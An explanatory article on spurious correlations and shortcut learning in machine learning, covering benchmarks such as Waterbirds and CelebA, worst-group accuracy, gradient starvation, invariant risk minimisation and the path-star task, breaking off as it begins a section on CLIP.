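# Spurious correlations in foundation models and generative models: why robustness to them remains an open problem

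## What is a spurious correlation, and how is reliance on one measured?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature of the input and the right answer that holds in the training data but may not hold where people use the model. A common example is a program that learns to name animals from photographs. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so the program can get nearly all its cows right by detecting grass, but it then fails when a cow is on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes this failure and its reverse, in which an image classifier labels an empty green hillside as a "herd of grazing sheep".

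Grass here is the spurious feature, because its link to the answer is unreliable. The core feature is the one that makes the answer right, in this case the animal's shape. A shortcut is a learned decision rule that uses the spurious feature in place of the core feature. The correlation is a property of the dataset, and a model trained on that dataset may or may not learn the shortcut. Animals can learn shortcuts too. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany, turned out in 1907 to be responding to involuntary cues in his questioner's body language.

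Developers easily miss shortcuts because they usually shuffle their data and test the model on a held-back part, which contains the same correlations as the rest. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing on more pictures with the same layout could not have shown which rule the network had learned. A distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, can tell such rules apart.

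Ordinary training does not tell them apart either. Its technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it consists of adjusting the model f until its average error over the n training examples is as small as possible:

average training error = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(x), y), summed over all training examples (x, y)

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) minimises a sum that counts a model's mistakes, regardless of why its other answers are correct. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) notes that ERM will favour the spurious feature when that feature is easier to learn.

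Much of the early work concerned discriminative models, which learn the probability of a label given an input, P(y | x). Such a model can use any feature that separates the labels in the training set, and its training doesn't require it to represent what a realistic cow looks like. A generative model learns the probability of the data itself, P(x), or P(x | y) when the data comes with a label or prompt, and it can produce new examples. A generative model of cow pictures has to represent the cow as well as the grass. That might make it less dependent on grass alone, but a model that has learned the pairing faithfully will also put grass under most of the cows it draws. Developers train a foundation model on broad data at large scale, and people then use it for many tasks, often zero-shot, meaning without any training examples for the task. The large language models behind chatbots are both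 generative models and foundation models.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The field's standard test case is Waterbirds, a set of doctored bird photographs introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). They cut birds out of an existing photo collection and pasted them onto backgrounds of either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo forest or broadleaf forest). They called seabirds and waterfowl "waterbirds" and every other species "landbirds". In the training set, they put 95% of each kind on the matching background and 5% on the other.

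In this literature, a group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds give four groups. *ExMap* (2024) lists their sizes. The last column of the table gives the score of a hypothetical rule that uses only the background and predicts "waterbird" whenever it contains water.

| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy of the background-only rule |
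|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% |

(A reader who checks these counts elsewhere may get confused. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) gives the same four training numbers but attaches them to the groups in another order. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the data, confirm that the 56 are waterbirds on land.)

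Two measures summarise a table like this. Write f(x) for the model's answer to input x, y for the right answer, p(g) for the share of examples that belong to group g, and P(f(x) = y | g) for the probability that the model is right on an example from group g. Then:

average accuracy = Σ p(g) × P(f(x) = y | g), summed over all groups g

worst-group accuracy = the minimum over groups g of P(f(x) = y | g)

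On the training mix, the background-only rule classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of 4,795 images correctly, a high average accuracy of 95.0%, even though it uses no information about the bird. It gets the other 240 images wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

Unlike worst-group accuracy, average accuracy also depends on the proportions of the groups. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the test set so that the rare groups would have enough images to measure, and the same rule scores 50% on the raw test images. When they report an average, they weight the group accuracies by the training proportions, which raises the rule's score back to 95%. Its worst-group accuracy is zero in both cases. Because the average is a weighted mean of the group accuracies, changing the proportions cannot push it below the worst of them. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound on average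 accuracy in use, provided that only the proportions change and not the images within each group.

Real networks fall between these extremes. Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to further train ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on other photographs, on Waterbirds. It classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. A network that ignored the bird would have scored zero on that group, so this one had learned something about birds, but it still relied on the background. After a single pass through the training data, the same kind of network was much closer to the background-only rule, with 93.8% accuracy on average and 6.7% on the worst group.

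These scores vary between studies. *ExMap* reports a worst-group accuracy of 76.8% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, compared with the 60.0% above, and the two teams trained for different lengths of time and with different settings. A claimed improvement of ten points therefore means little unless the comparison model went through the same procedure.

The other widely used dataset is CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, so hair colour is the core feature, and gender is the spurious one. *Freeze then Train* (2022) calculates that women make up 94.3% of the blond people in the dataset. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show a blond man.

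On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues' ERM model had an average accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. The worst-group figure is consistent with 74 correct answers on the 180 blond men in the test set, and with 180 images, chance alone can move it by about seven points either way.

It is unclear how well results on these two datasets carry over to modern systems. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) concludes that Waterbirds should not be the main measure of how well a model learns features, especially after large-scale pretraining. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the benchmarks disagree substantially, with the best methods on one doing poorly on another, and that some benchmarks do not meaningfully measure a method's performance. Researchers still use Waterbirds. *Automated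 Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), for example, includes a Waterbirds prompt for Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text), with an instruction to ignore the background. Because this instruction identifies the spurious feature, a good score would not show how the model behaves without the warning.

### Three ways to detect reliance

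Comparing accuracy between groups is the most common test and, where someone has already labelled the suspected feature, the easiest. A large gap establishes that the model fails where the correlation breaks, but does not fully establish why. In CelebA, for example, most women, like most men, are not blond, so the most accurate rule based only on gender is to answer "not blond" for everybody. That rule is right on 85% of the training images but never detects a blond person. The network's poor score on blond men therefore cannot come from gender alone. It probably arises both because the model treats being male as evidence against blond hair and because it has seen very few blond men from which to learn. The gap does not show how much each contributes. A small gap does not rule out reliance on other spurious features, because the test covers only the feature that someone thought to label.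 Bell and colleagues' doubts about the benchmarks apply here too, since the result depends on how well the groups are chosen.

Counterfactual pairs, which are two inputs that differ only in the feature under test, give more direct evidence of cause. For instance, the same duck can be pasted onto a lake and into a forest. If the model's answer changes, the background caused the change, because nothing else differed. The rarity of forest ducks in the training data may well explain how the model came to rely on the background, but it is no longer an alternative explanation for the difference in answers. A related test puts two conflicting cues in one image. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant. Another variant removes the suspected feature. For example, *ExMap* includes a version of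 the Waterbirds test set without backgrounds.

It is hard to change only the spurious feature. A bird on a blank background resembles nothing in the training set, so an error on it may reflect the strangeness of the image rather than a dependence on lakes. Backgrounds are also among the easiest features to swap. Changing the apparent gender of a face means changing the jaw, the brows and often the hair, which the CelebA model is supposed to use. An unchanged answer is also weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on the feature. It covers one pair of images and one kind of edit, and the same model may still use the feature when the bird is smaller or half hidden.

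Attribution methods take a single answer and estimate how much each region of an image, or each word of a text, contributed to it, usually as a heatmap. They can reveal a feature that nobody suspected beforehand. The best-known example comes from a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, retold by Bell and Wang (2024) in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. The study trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several American hospitals. Heatmaps showed the network responding to a metal token that radiology technicians place in the corner of the image. The token's placement differs slightly between hospitals, and so does the share of patients with pneumonia, so a network that can recognise the hospital can guess the diagnosis fairly well.

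A heatmap shows which part of an image the model relies on, but not which feature it uses there. Bright pixels on the cat could mean that the model is using the outline or the fur. In the X-ray case, the bright corner became convincing because other evidence supported it. The network could identify hospital systems almost perfectly, and Geirhos and colleagues report that its performance was surprisingly low on scans from hospitals it had not seen. Heatmaps seem best suited to generating hypotheses, which a counterfactual pair or a shifted test set can then confirm or rule out.

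Identifying spurious correlations and measuring reliance on them is harder for foundation models because their training data are too large for anyone to list the correlations in them. Apart from a few benchmarks, almost no datasets have group labels.

### What "spurious" means, and to whom

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other and the link comes from coincidence or a third factor. Machine-learning researchers rarely use the term in that sense. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts and recorded each paper's objection to such correlations. Only 12 (4%) base it on causation. The most common objection, found in 126 papers (44%), is that the correlation does not generalise beyond the training data. Others are that it is irrelevant to the task (104 papers, 36%), that it is harmful (80, 28%), and that a human would not use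 it (53, 18%). The counts add up to more than 287 because many papers give more than one objection.

Individual papers also shift between definitions. Ye and colleagues begin their formal treatment with the statistical sense, "correlations that do not imply causation", but in their abstract they call such features spurious because they tend to change when the data distribution shifts. Bell and Wang give an example that shows these are different properties. The range of the tide correlates with how bright the night is. Neither causes the other; the phase of the moon drives both, so the correlation is spurious by the causal definition. It is not spurious by the stability definition, because the moon will keep affecting both in the same way, and a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night sky might do reasonably well. The correlation harms nobody, and whether it is relevant,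 or one a human would use, depends on who is predicting tides and what instruments they have.

A correlation can also be stable but harmful. Online abuse targets minority groups, so comments that mention these groups are more likely than average to be toxic. Bell and Wang regard this correlation as true and stable, but a filter that uses it will flag harmless comments in which people mention that they belong to such a group. The correlation is therefore spurious if the term means harmful, but not if it means unstable.

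Relevance and human-likeness are the loosest of the tests. ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, has a class for the tench, a kind of fish, and Bell and Wang reproduce an image from it in which a person is holding up a catch. The person counts as irrelevant background only because the permitted labels include "tench" but not "angler". Under the human-likeness test, cues that people don't use count as spurious, but a hospital that buys a diagnostic system may want it to use the very cues that its doctors miss.

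Stability has the practical advantage that it can be tested once the place of use is specified, though many papers never specify this. Bell and Wang point out that no correlation survives every possible shift, so requiring features to generalise everywhere would make all of them spurious. A feature is therefore spurious only relative to a place of use. In a birdwatcher's phone app, where most ducks really are on water, a model that gives some weight to water will probably be right more often than one that gives it none. Worst-group accuracy penalises that model because it counts the few ducks in the forest as heavily as the many ordinary images. Using this metric is a judgement about which errors matter, which is easy to defend when the small group consists of patients or job applicants but less obviously right when it consists of duck photos.

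Researchers still agree that the problem exists and that they have not solved it. The organisers of the *Workshop on Spurious Correlation and Shortcut Learning*, held at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), wrote that these problems "continue to hinder the robustness, reliability, and ethical deployment of machine learning systems". They asked for better benchmarks, repairs that work in real applications and a deeper understanding of the phenomenon. People who propose a workshop have to argue that its subject matters, so the statement is a fair guide to specialist opinion but not a measurement. The programme is perhaps more informative, because it included papers on spurious correlations in multimodal language models, in the post-training of language models and in diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, as well as in image classifiers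 of the Waterbirds kind.

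## Why does training favour shortcuts, and why does more of the same data not cure it?

Models learn shortcuts for two separate reasons. First, gradient-based training tends to fit easy features early, which leaves little signal for learning anything else, even when a perfectly predictive core feature is available. Second, several rules may fit every training example equally well, so nothing in the dataset favours the intended rule. A better training method could in principle solve the first problem, but solving the second requires information from outside the dataset.

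### How an easy feature crowds out the core feature

The mechanism appears even in logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score, the log-odds of one label against the other. Gradient descent then changes each weight in proportion to the rate at which the total loss falls as that weight grows.

Take 1,000 training examples with labels +1 and −1, and two features that are also +1 or −1. The core feature always equals the label. The cue, say the background, equals the label in 950 examples and has the opposite sign in the other 50. With the usual loss for classifiers (cross-entropy, or log-loss), the gradient on the core feature's weight is

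core gradient = Σ (1 − probability the model gives to the right label), summed over all examples

At the start all the weights are zero and the model gives each label a probability of one half, so the core gradient is 1,000 × 0.5 = 500. Now let the model learn the cue alone. The best cue-only fit gives a probability of 0.95 to the label that the cue indicates, which corresponds to log-odds of ln 19, or about 2.94. The core gradient is then

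950 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 + 47.5 = 95

It has fallen by 81%, although the model has learned nothing about the core feature. With ten times as many examples in the same mix, it would fall from 5,000 to 950, which is also 81%.

The example also shows that a cue must be larger than the core feature to get a head start in training. If the two are the same size, the initial gradient on the cue's weight is 950 × 0.5 − 50 × 0.5 = 450, slightly less than the core feature's 500. If the cue instead takes the values +10 and −10, each early training step moves the score 90 times as far through the cue as through the core feature. A background that fills most of a photograph is large in roughly this sense.

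In a model with only these two weights, a gradient of 95 would eventually shift the reliance to the core feature, because nothing else gets the 50 exceptions right. A large network can instead memorise the exceptions from incidental details, such as a particular twig or a patch of noise. The exceptions then stop contributing their 47.5 to the gradient and no longer hold down the cue's weight. If the cue's log-odds rise to 6, the 950 ordinary examples contribute only about 2.3 to the gradient. The Waterbirds network that Sagawa and colleagues trained is consistent with this explanation, since it got every exception in the training set right but did poorly on such images in the test set.

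Researchers call this effect gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines it more generally. Each feature has a strength s, and the trained network's response to it, z, measures how much the outputs depend on that feature. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 lowers the final response to feature 2 (dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0). The paper proves that this happens when feature 1 is stronger and the two are weakly coupled through the training examples. The proof assumes two classes, two features and a network so wide that its internal features hardly change during training, an idealisation called the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. Real networks do change their features, so the theorem is better evidence that the mechanism exists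 than of its size.

A small experiment in the same paper does not depend on that idealisation. A network with 500 hidden units sorted points on a plane into two classes. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, it used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, a different optimiser and common forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

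### Predictive features and available features

Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, which is called simplicity bias. The concept is awkward because researchers define "simple" in several incompatible ways and sometimes come close to defining it as whatever the network learns first. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) make it more testable by separating a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily the model can extract it from the input.

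They built artificial datasets in which they could set the two independently, and measured how much more a trained model relied on the shortcut than a statistically optimal classifier would. (They used this comparison because the optimal classifier also gives some weight to the weaker of two informative but imperfect features.) The core feature was right 90% of the time. When the shortcut was right only 85% of the time but was amplified 64-fold, networks relied on it too much, and deeper networks did so more. In an image version, each picture contained a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, relied too heavily on the larger shape even when its colour predicted the label less reliably.

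The same pattern appeared on Waterbirds. As the team made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. Accuracy on those images improved when the team enlarged the bird, blanked out patches of the background or removed the background's colour. This is useful evidence because none of these changes affects how well the background predicts the label.

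Hermann and colleagues also offer a proof that linear networks have no availability bias and that networks with ReLU units (a common nonlinear component) do. Write a for a feature's availability and μ for a quantity that rises with its predictivity. The ReLU network is biased towards the more available of two features when

(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²) × (a₁ − a₂) > 0

When features are equally predictive, the network always favours the more available one. This result applies to very wide two-layer networks and relies on several approximations. The bias appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, which shows its direction but hardly suggests a strong effect. The paper's conclusion that shortcut bias is inevitable in nonlinear networks therefore seems stronger than the proof alone supports, though the experiments are consistent with it.

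The two properties are also less independent in practice than in the artificial datasets. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how closely a shortcut tracked the true label and found that the shortcut's measured availability rose with the correlation. A stronger correlation may therefore make a shortcut both more useful and easier to learn.

### Margins and memorised exceptions

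On Waterbirds and CelebA the core feature determines the label completely, so the shortcut adds no information. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, ask why trained models rely on it anyway. Their explanation uses the margin, which is the model's score multiplied by the label (+1 or −1). The margin is positive for a right answer and grows with confidence. Cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow but never reaches zero, and in a linear model that can fit all its training data, gradient descent ends up close to the maximum-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights of any solution that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

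A preference for small weights favours large features. A core feature of size 1 needs a weight of 1 to produce a margin of 1, while a spurious cue of size 10 needs a weight of only 0.1. The squared weights are 1 and 0.01. The cue gives the exceptions, where it points to the wrong label, a margin of −1, and the model has to raise that to +1 by some other means. Suppose there are 50 exceptions and the input also contains 5,000 features of pure noise. The model can memorise the exceptions using a combination of noise features that has only a small effect on all the other examples and adds about 0.04 to the sum of squared weights. Using the cue and memorising the exceptions therefore gives a total of roughly 0.05, compared with 1 for using the core feature.

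Puli and colleagues prove a general version of this for data with a large cue, few exceptions and enough noise features. In an experiment less extreme than the arithmetic above, they trained a linear model with 300 features on 1,000 examples, where a cue of size 10 agreed with the label 90% of the time. The model classified every training example correctly. On test data where the cue agreed with the label 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, with about 90% on the examples where the cue agreed and about 30% on the rest. This happened even though the model had fewer adjustable weights than training examples, whereas many researchers attribute shortcuts to over-parameterisation, which means having more weights than examples.

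A linear model fails here even though Hermann and colleagues found linear models nearly unbiased, so linearity alone does not protect a model from shortcuts. The most likely reason for the difference is that their data came from two underlying features and contained no spare noise that a model could use to memorise exceptions.

### Regularisation and model size

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study how regularisation, the common practice of penalising large weights, affects a model's reliance on spurious features. To measure that reliance in a picture of a boat on a blue background, for example, they would replace the boat with an unrelated object and test how strongly the model's output still correlates with the label "boat". For linear regression, they derive this quantity from the correlations in the data and from λ, the strength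 of a ridge penalty (λ times the sum of the squared weights).

The simplest version has one core feature, which equals the label, and one cue, both of unit size, with a correlation α between them. With unlimited data, the weight on the cue comes out as

cue weight = αλ / ((1 + λ)² − α²)

With no penalty, the cue gets a weight of zero. If the cue agrees with the label 95% of the time, α is 0.9, and a modest penalty of λ = 0.1 gives the cue a weight of 0.225 and the core feature 0.725. The penalty favours this split because two correlated features can fit the labels with a smaller sum of squared weights than one feature would need alone. The formula already assumes unlimited data, so more examples won't remove the reliance on the cue while λ is fixed.

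Developers usually choose λ by tuning on held-out data from the same source as the training data, and the value they choose will probably not be zero. Bombari and Mondelli prove, for Gaussian data with enough examples, that the λ with the lowest error on such data lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and still rising. Tuning therefore selects for some reliance on the feature, because the feature helps prediction on data from that source.

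They also define simplicity in a way that can be measured without training a model. A spurious feature is simple if most of its variation lies along a few directions, as with backgrounds that are mostly one shade of blue. When they processed the backgrounds in photographs of boats and trucks to spread the variation more evenly across directions, the model relied less on the backgrounds.

Their result on model size concerns random-features models, which are networks whose first layer stays fixed at random values. When such a model has many more weights than examples, it makes the same predictions as a linear model with a ridge penalty, even if the developer applied none. The size of this hidden penalty depends on the type of unit. It was about 0.05 with one standard unit, and the model picked up the spurious correlation. With a nearly linear unit it was about 0.005, and the model hardly picked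 up the correlation. A fully trained two-layer network also kept its spurious correlations with almost no explicit penalty, as the theory would predict, though the proof doesn't cover that kind of network.

In these models, more data helps under some conditions. Linear regression without a penalty learns almost no spurious correlation when there are many more examples than features. In the setting of Puli and colleagues, a larger dataset with the same mix contains more exceptions, and a model of fixed size eventually can't memorise them easily. So more of the same data can weaken this cause when the core feature predicts the label perfectly and the model stays the same size. But developers usually enlarge the model along with the data, and when a correlation has almost no exceptions, even a very large dataset contains few of them.

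### When the data fit more than one rule

No amount of data helps if the correlation has no exceptions, as when every cow in a training set stands on grass and every camel on sand.

| Photograph | Rule A: go by the animal | Rule B: go by the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Training: cow on grass | cow | cow |
| Training: camel on sand | camel | camel |
| In use: cow on sand | cow | camel |
| In use: camel on grass | camel | cow |

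Both rules have zero training error, and a million more photographs from the same places would only repeat the first two rows. The dataset also doesn't determine whether Rule A or Rule B is correct. If the people who collected the pictures wanted to map pasture and desert, and used the animals' names as labels, Rule B would be correct, even though the images and labels would be exactly the same.

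Exceptions do not always remove the ambiguity. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) construct two processes that produce statistically identical data but have different core features. Each process generates images of coloured digits in two environments (settings where data are collected, such as two hospitals). In the first process, the digit's shape determines the label, with a fixed error rate, and colour depends on the label. In the second, shape and colour swap roles.

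| How often the feature agrees with the label | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape determines the label: shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shape determines the label: colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Colour determines the label: shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Colour determines the label: colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

After pooling, each combination of shape, colour and label has the same frequency under both processes, so no algorithm that receives only images and labels can determine which process produced them. Lin and colleagues generalise the example by proving that, for any dataset of this kind with a spurious feature related to the label, another process yields the same distribution with a different set of core features.

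They then trained several methods on both versions and tested each on data where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) and LfF (learning from failures) try to find the spurious feature without environment labels, partly from the mistakes of a deliberately biased model. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is given the environment labels.

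| Method | Environment labels? | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary training on the core feature alone | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Every method without environment labels did badly on one of the two versions. EIIL appears to succeed on the first but fails badly on the second, because it treats the feature that ordinary training relies on most as spurious. That assumption holds on benchmarks like Waterbirds, whose makers chose a feature that is easy to learn as the spurious one.

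Despite the theorem, knowledge from outside the dataset can help. Anyone who knows that a digit's shape defines it can choose correctly. Lin and colleagues show that weaker outside information can also be enough under certain conditions. Their method infers the environments from information such as when or where each example was collected.

### What several environments add, and where the method fails

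The table of percentages above shows why environments help. When shape determines the label, its agreement is 75% in both environments, while colour's moves from 80% to 90%. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed IRM in 2019 to exploit this difference. The method looks for a representation Φ of the input, roughly a choice of which features to keep, such that one classifier β on top of it is the best possible in every environment at once:

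minimise the average error of β on Φ over all environments, subject to β being the best classifier on Φ in each environment

The best classifier based on colour alone uses log-odds of ln 4 (1.39) in the first environment and ln 9 (2.20) in the second, so no single colour classifier is best in both. The best classifier based on shape alone uses ln 3 (1.10) in both, so the constraint rules out colour and keeps shape. The constraint is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version adds a penalty for the gradient of each environment's error with respect to β. This gradient is zero when β is already the best for that environment.

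In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) examined when invariant risk minimization (IRM) works, even with unlimited data and correct environment labels. If the observed data are a linear function of the underlying features, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more training environments than dimensions along which the spurious features vary. Otherwise, it relies on spurious features. If backgrounds vary along 100 independent dimensions, for example, IRM needs at least 101 environments, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect real problems to have far fewer environments than dimensions. With too few environments, there is even a predictor that uses only spurious features and has a lower training error than the right one.

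For nonlinear data, such as images and text, there provably exists a misleading solution that almost satisfies the penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the right predictor on the training environments. In a sufficiently different environment it behaves like ordinary ERM, and its accuracy is close to zero where the spurious correlation reverses. Training may not arrive at this solution, but a good value of the objective can't rule it out.

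In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found that the practical version of IRM can miss the invariant feature and generalise worse than ERM, even on very simple problems modelled on the examples that motivated IRM. They also found that it is very sensitive to which examples are in the sample. Data from several environments contain information that pooled data lack, but nobody has shown that IRM can reliably extract it from data as complex as photographs.

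### Next-word prediction and denoising

Language models and image generators learn from different objectives, but both causes carry over. A language model trains to give a high probability to each next word (strictly a token, which may be part of a word) given the words before it:

loss = −Σ log P(next token | all earlier tokens)

Language model pretraining is empirical risk minimisation (ERM) with the next token as the label. Any cue that raises the probability of the right token lowers the loss, whatever the reason the cue and the token occur together. If "grass" nearly always follows "the cow was eating", a model that predicts "grass" is doing its training task well. The cue becomes spurious only when someone uses the model for a different purpose, such as answering a question about a particular cow that is eating hay.

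Many image generators learn by denoising, which means estimating an original picture from a caption and a copy of the picture with random noise added. With squared error as the loss, the best estimate is the average of all the originals compatible with that input. Suppose the noise hides almost everything, the caption is "a cow", and 95% of the cows in the training set stand on grass. The best estimate for the ground is then 95% grass and 5% whatever the other cows stand on. A fainter cue elsewhere in the picture that this cow is on a beach can improve the estimate only in the remaining 5% of cases, as with the core feature in the logistic-regression example. If every cow stands on grass, nothing in the training set shows whether the caption refers to the animal or to the whole scene.

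Having to model the whole input may still reduce a model's reliance on the easiest cue, so generative classifiers are one of the candidate repairs discussed later. Web data also come from many sources, which might act as a large set of environments. But ordinary training pools these sources without labelling them, so any benefit has to come from the variety itself. The next section covers evidence on this from the image-text model CLIP.

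### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task to show that next-token training can produce a shortcut that leaves too little signal for learning the real problem. The model receives a list of the edges in a star-shaped graph, which has several arms leading out from a central start node. It is also given the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm, and has to write out the path between them, from start to goal. Only the first step involves a choice, and an easy way to make it is to trace the arm back from the goal to the centre.

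Training does not lead the model to that method, because the standard procedure, teacher forcing, supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step. In an arm that runs 29, 12, 6, 59, 2, where 29 is the start and 2 the goal, the model can predict 6 just by looking up the edge that leaves 12, and it can predict 59 and 2 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat. Three of the four predictions after the start node need no search, so only the prediction of 12 can train the model to search. According to *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), that early decision gets too little gradient signal for the model to learn it.

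Both the Transformer, the usual architecture of language models, and an alternative called Mamba failed on new graphs from the same distribution. They had not learned the first step. This differs from the more familiar problem of small errors accumulating as a model writes, which can happen even when the model has learned the right next step and only sometimes gets it wrong. (With a 1% chance of error per token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is over 86%.) Models trained with the earlier answer tokens hidden, which removes the lookup, solved the task in some settings.

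Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that the same failure would affect harder planning tasks such as writing stories. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that their attempt to fix the failure by hiding the earlier answer tokens did not work consistently, but that even this partial success supported their view that teacher forcing was at fault. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes much of this, but he confirmed the basic failure with small models trained from scratch. The models did not learn the task even with graphs of only nine nodes and new graphs generated throughout a run of 100 million samples, which directly shows that more of the same data may not help.

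Small changes to the data did help. The models could learn the task, at least on small graphs, when Frydenlund masked some of the earlier answer tokens, trained on branching trees instead of plain arms, mixed graphs of different sizes, or let the goal be any node on the arm. Some of these changes leave the edge lookup fully available, so the shortcut cannot be the only cause of the failure. He argues that the changes work because they break the problem into smaller versions of itself. For instance, a model that learns to reach a goal two steps from the centre has learned part of what it needs to reach one four steps away.

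He also tested whether choosing the arm is the hard part. In one set of experiments, the models first had to write out the first and last node of every arm. They could list the nodes at one end in the right order but could not match them with the nodes at the other end, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. This suggests that the difficulty is tracing the arm and that planning plays little part. None of his methods scaled well to larger graphs, and he warns against treating the task as a stand-in for planning in ordinary language. He leaves open whether a learned shortcut actively prevents a model from learning the right method or is mostly what remains when the model fails to learn it. The conjecture about story-writing has little support, but it remains true that a shortcut can take up most of the supervision in next-token training.

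### When a spurious feature is worth using

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) argues that discarding a spurious feature wastes information, and that a model should instead adapt how it uses the feature to each setting. The argument is strongest when the core feature is imperfect. In the coloured-digit data, shape predicts the label only 75% of the time, so a model that ignores colour cannot exceed 75% accuracy. If colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one setting and 10% in another, a model could use colour in both by reversing the association in the second.

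| How the model uses colour | Accuracy where colour agrees 90% of the time | Accuracy where colour agrees 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it and uses shape | 75% | 75% |
| Always uses it as in the first place | 90% | 10% |
| Adapts its use to each place | 90% | 90% |

The difficulty is knowing which way colour points in a new place without labelled examples from it. The paper's solution is to use the predictions from shape as provisional labels and to correct for their known error rate. If colour agrees with the true label at an unknown rate a, it will agree with the shape-based prediction at a rate of

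q = 0.75a + 0.25(1 − a)

and therefore a = (q − 0.25) / 0.5. If colour and the shape-based prediction agree on 30% of the unlabelled images, a is 0.10, and the model should read colour in reverse. A predictor that is right only three times in four can in this way train one that is right nine times in ten.

The method needs a feature that has the same relation to the label everywhere and is informative in the new place. If shape were right only half the time, q would be 0.5 whatever the value of a, and the images would provide no information about colour. Shape and colour must also be independent once the label is known. If they tended to be wrong on the same images, the formula would give the wrong rate.

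Adaptation also requires knowing which feature is stable. The paper assumes that an earlier method such as IRM has found it, so the limits that Rosenfeld and colleagues proved also apply here. When the core feature fully determines the label, as the bird does on Waterbirds, a model that can identify it perfectly gains nothing from the background. Adaptation also needs a batch of unlabelled examples from one place at a time. A hospital can collect these from its own scanners, but a chatbot with users in thousands of different settings usually can't.

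## Did web-scale pretraining make image recognition robust?

Web-scale pretraining made image recognition models more accurate on unusual photographs, but they still do clearly worse on these than on typical ones. Web photographs come from many sources, and this variety might protect a model from shortcuts. From 2021 to about 2023, many researchers believed that web-scale training had largely solved distribution shift in image recognition. Their main evidence was CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021. Later tests showed that a gap in accuracy remained, and researchers disagree about how much of it comes from spurious features.

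CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers x, the other turns a text into a list t of the same length, and the score of a pair is the cosine of the angle between them:

score(image, text) = (x · t) / (‖x‖ ‖t‖)

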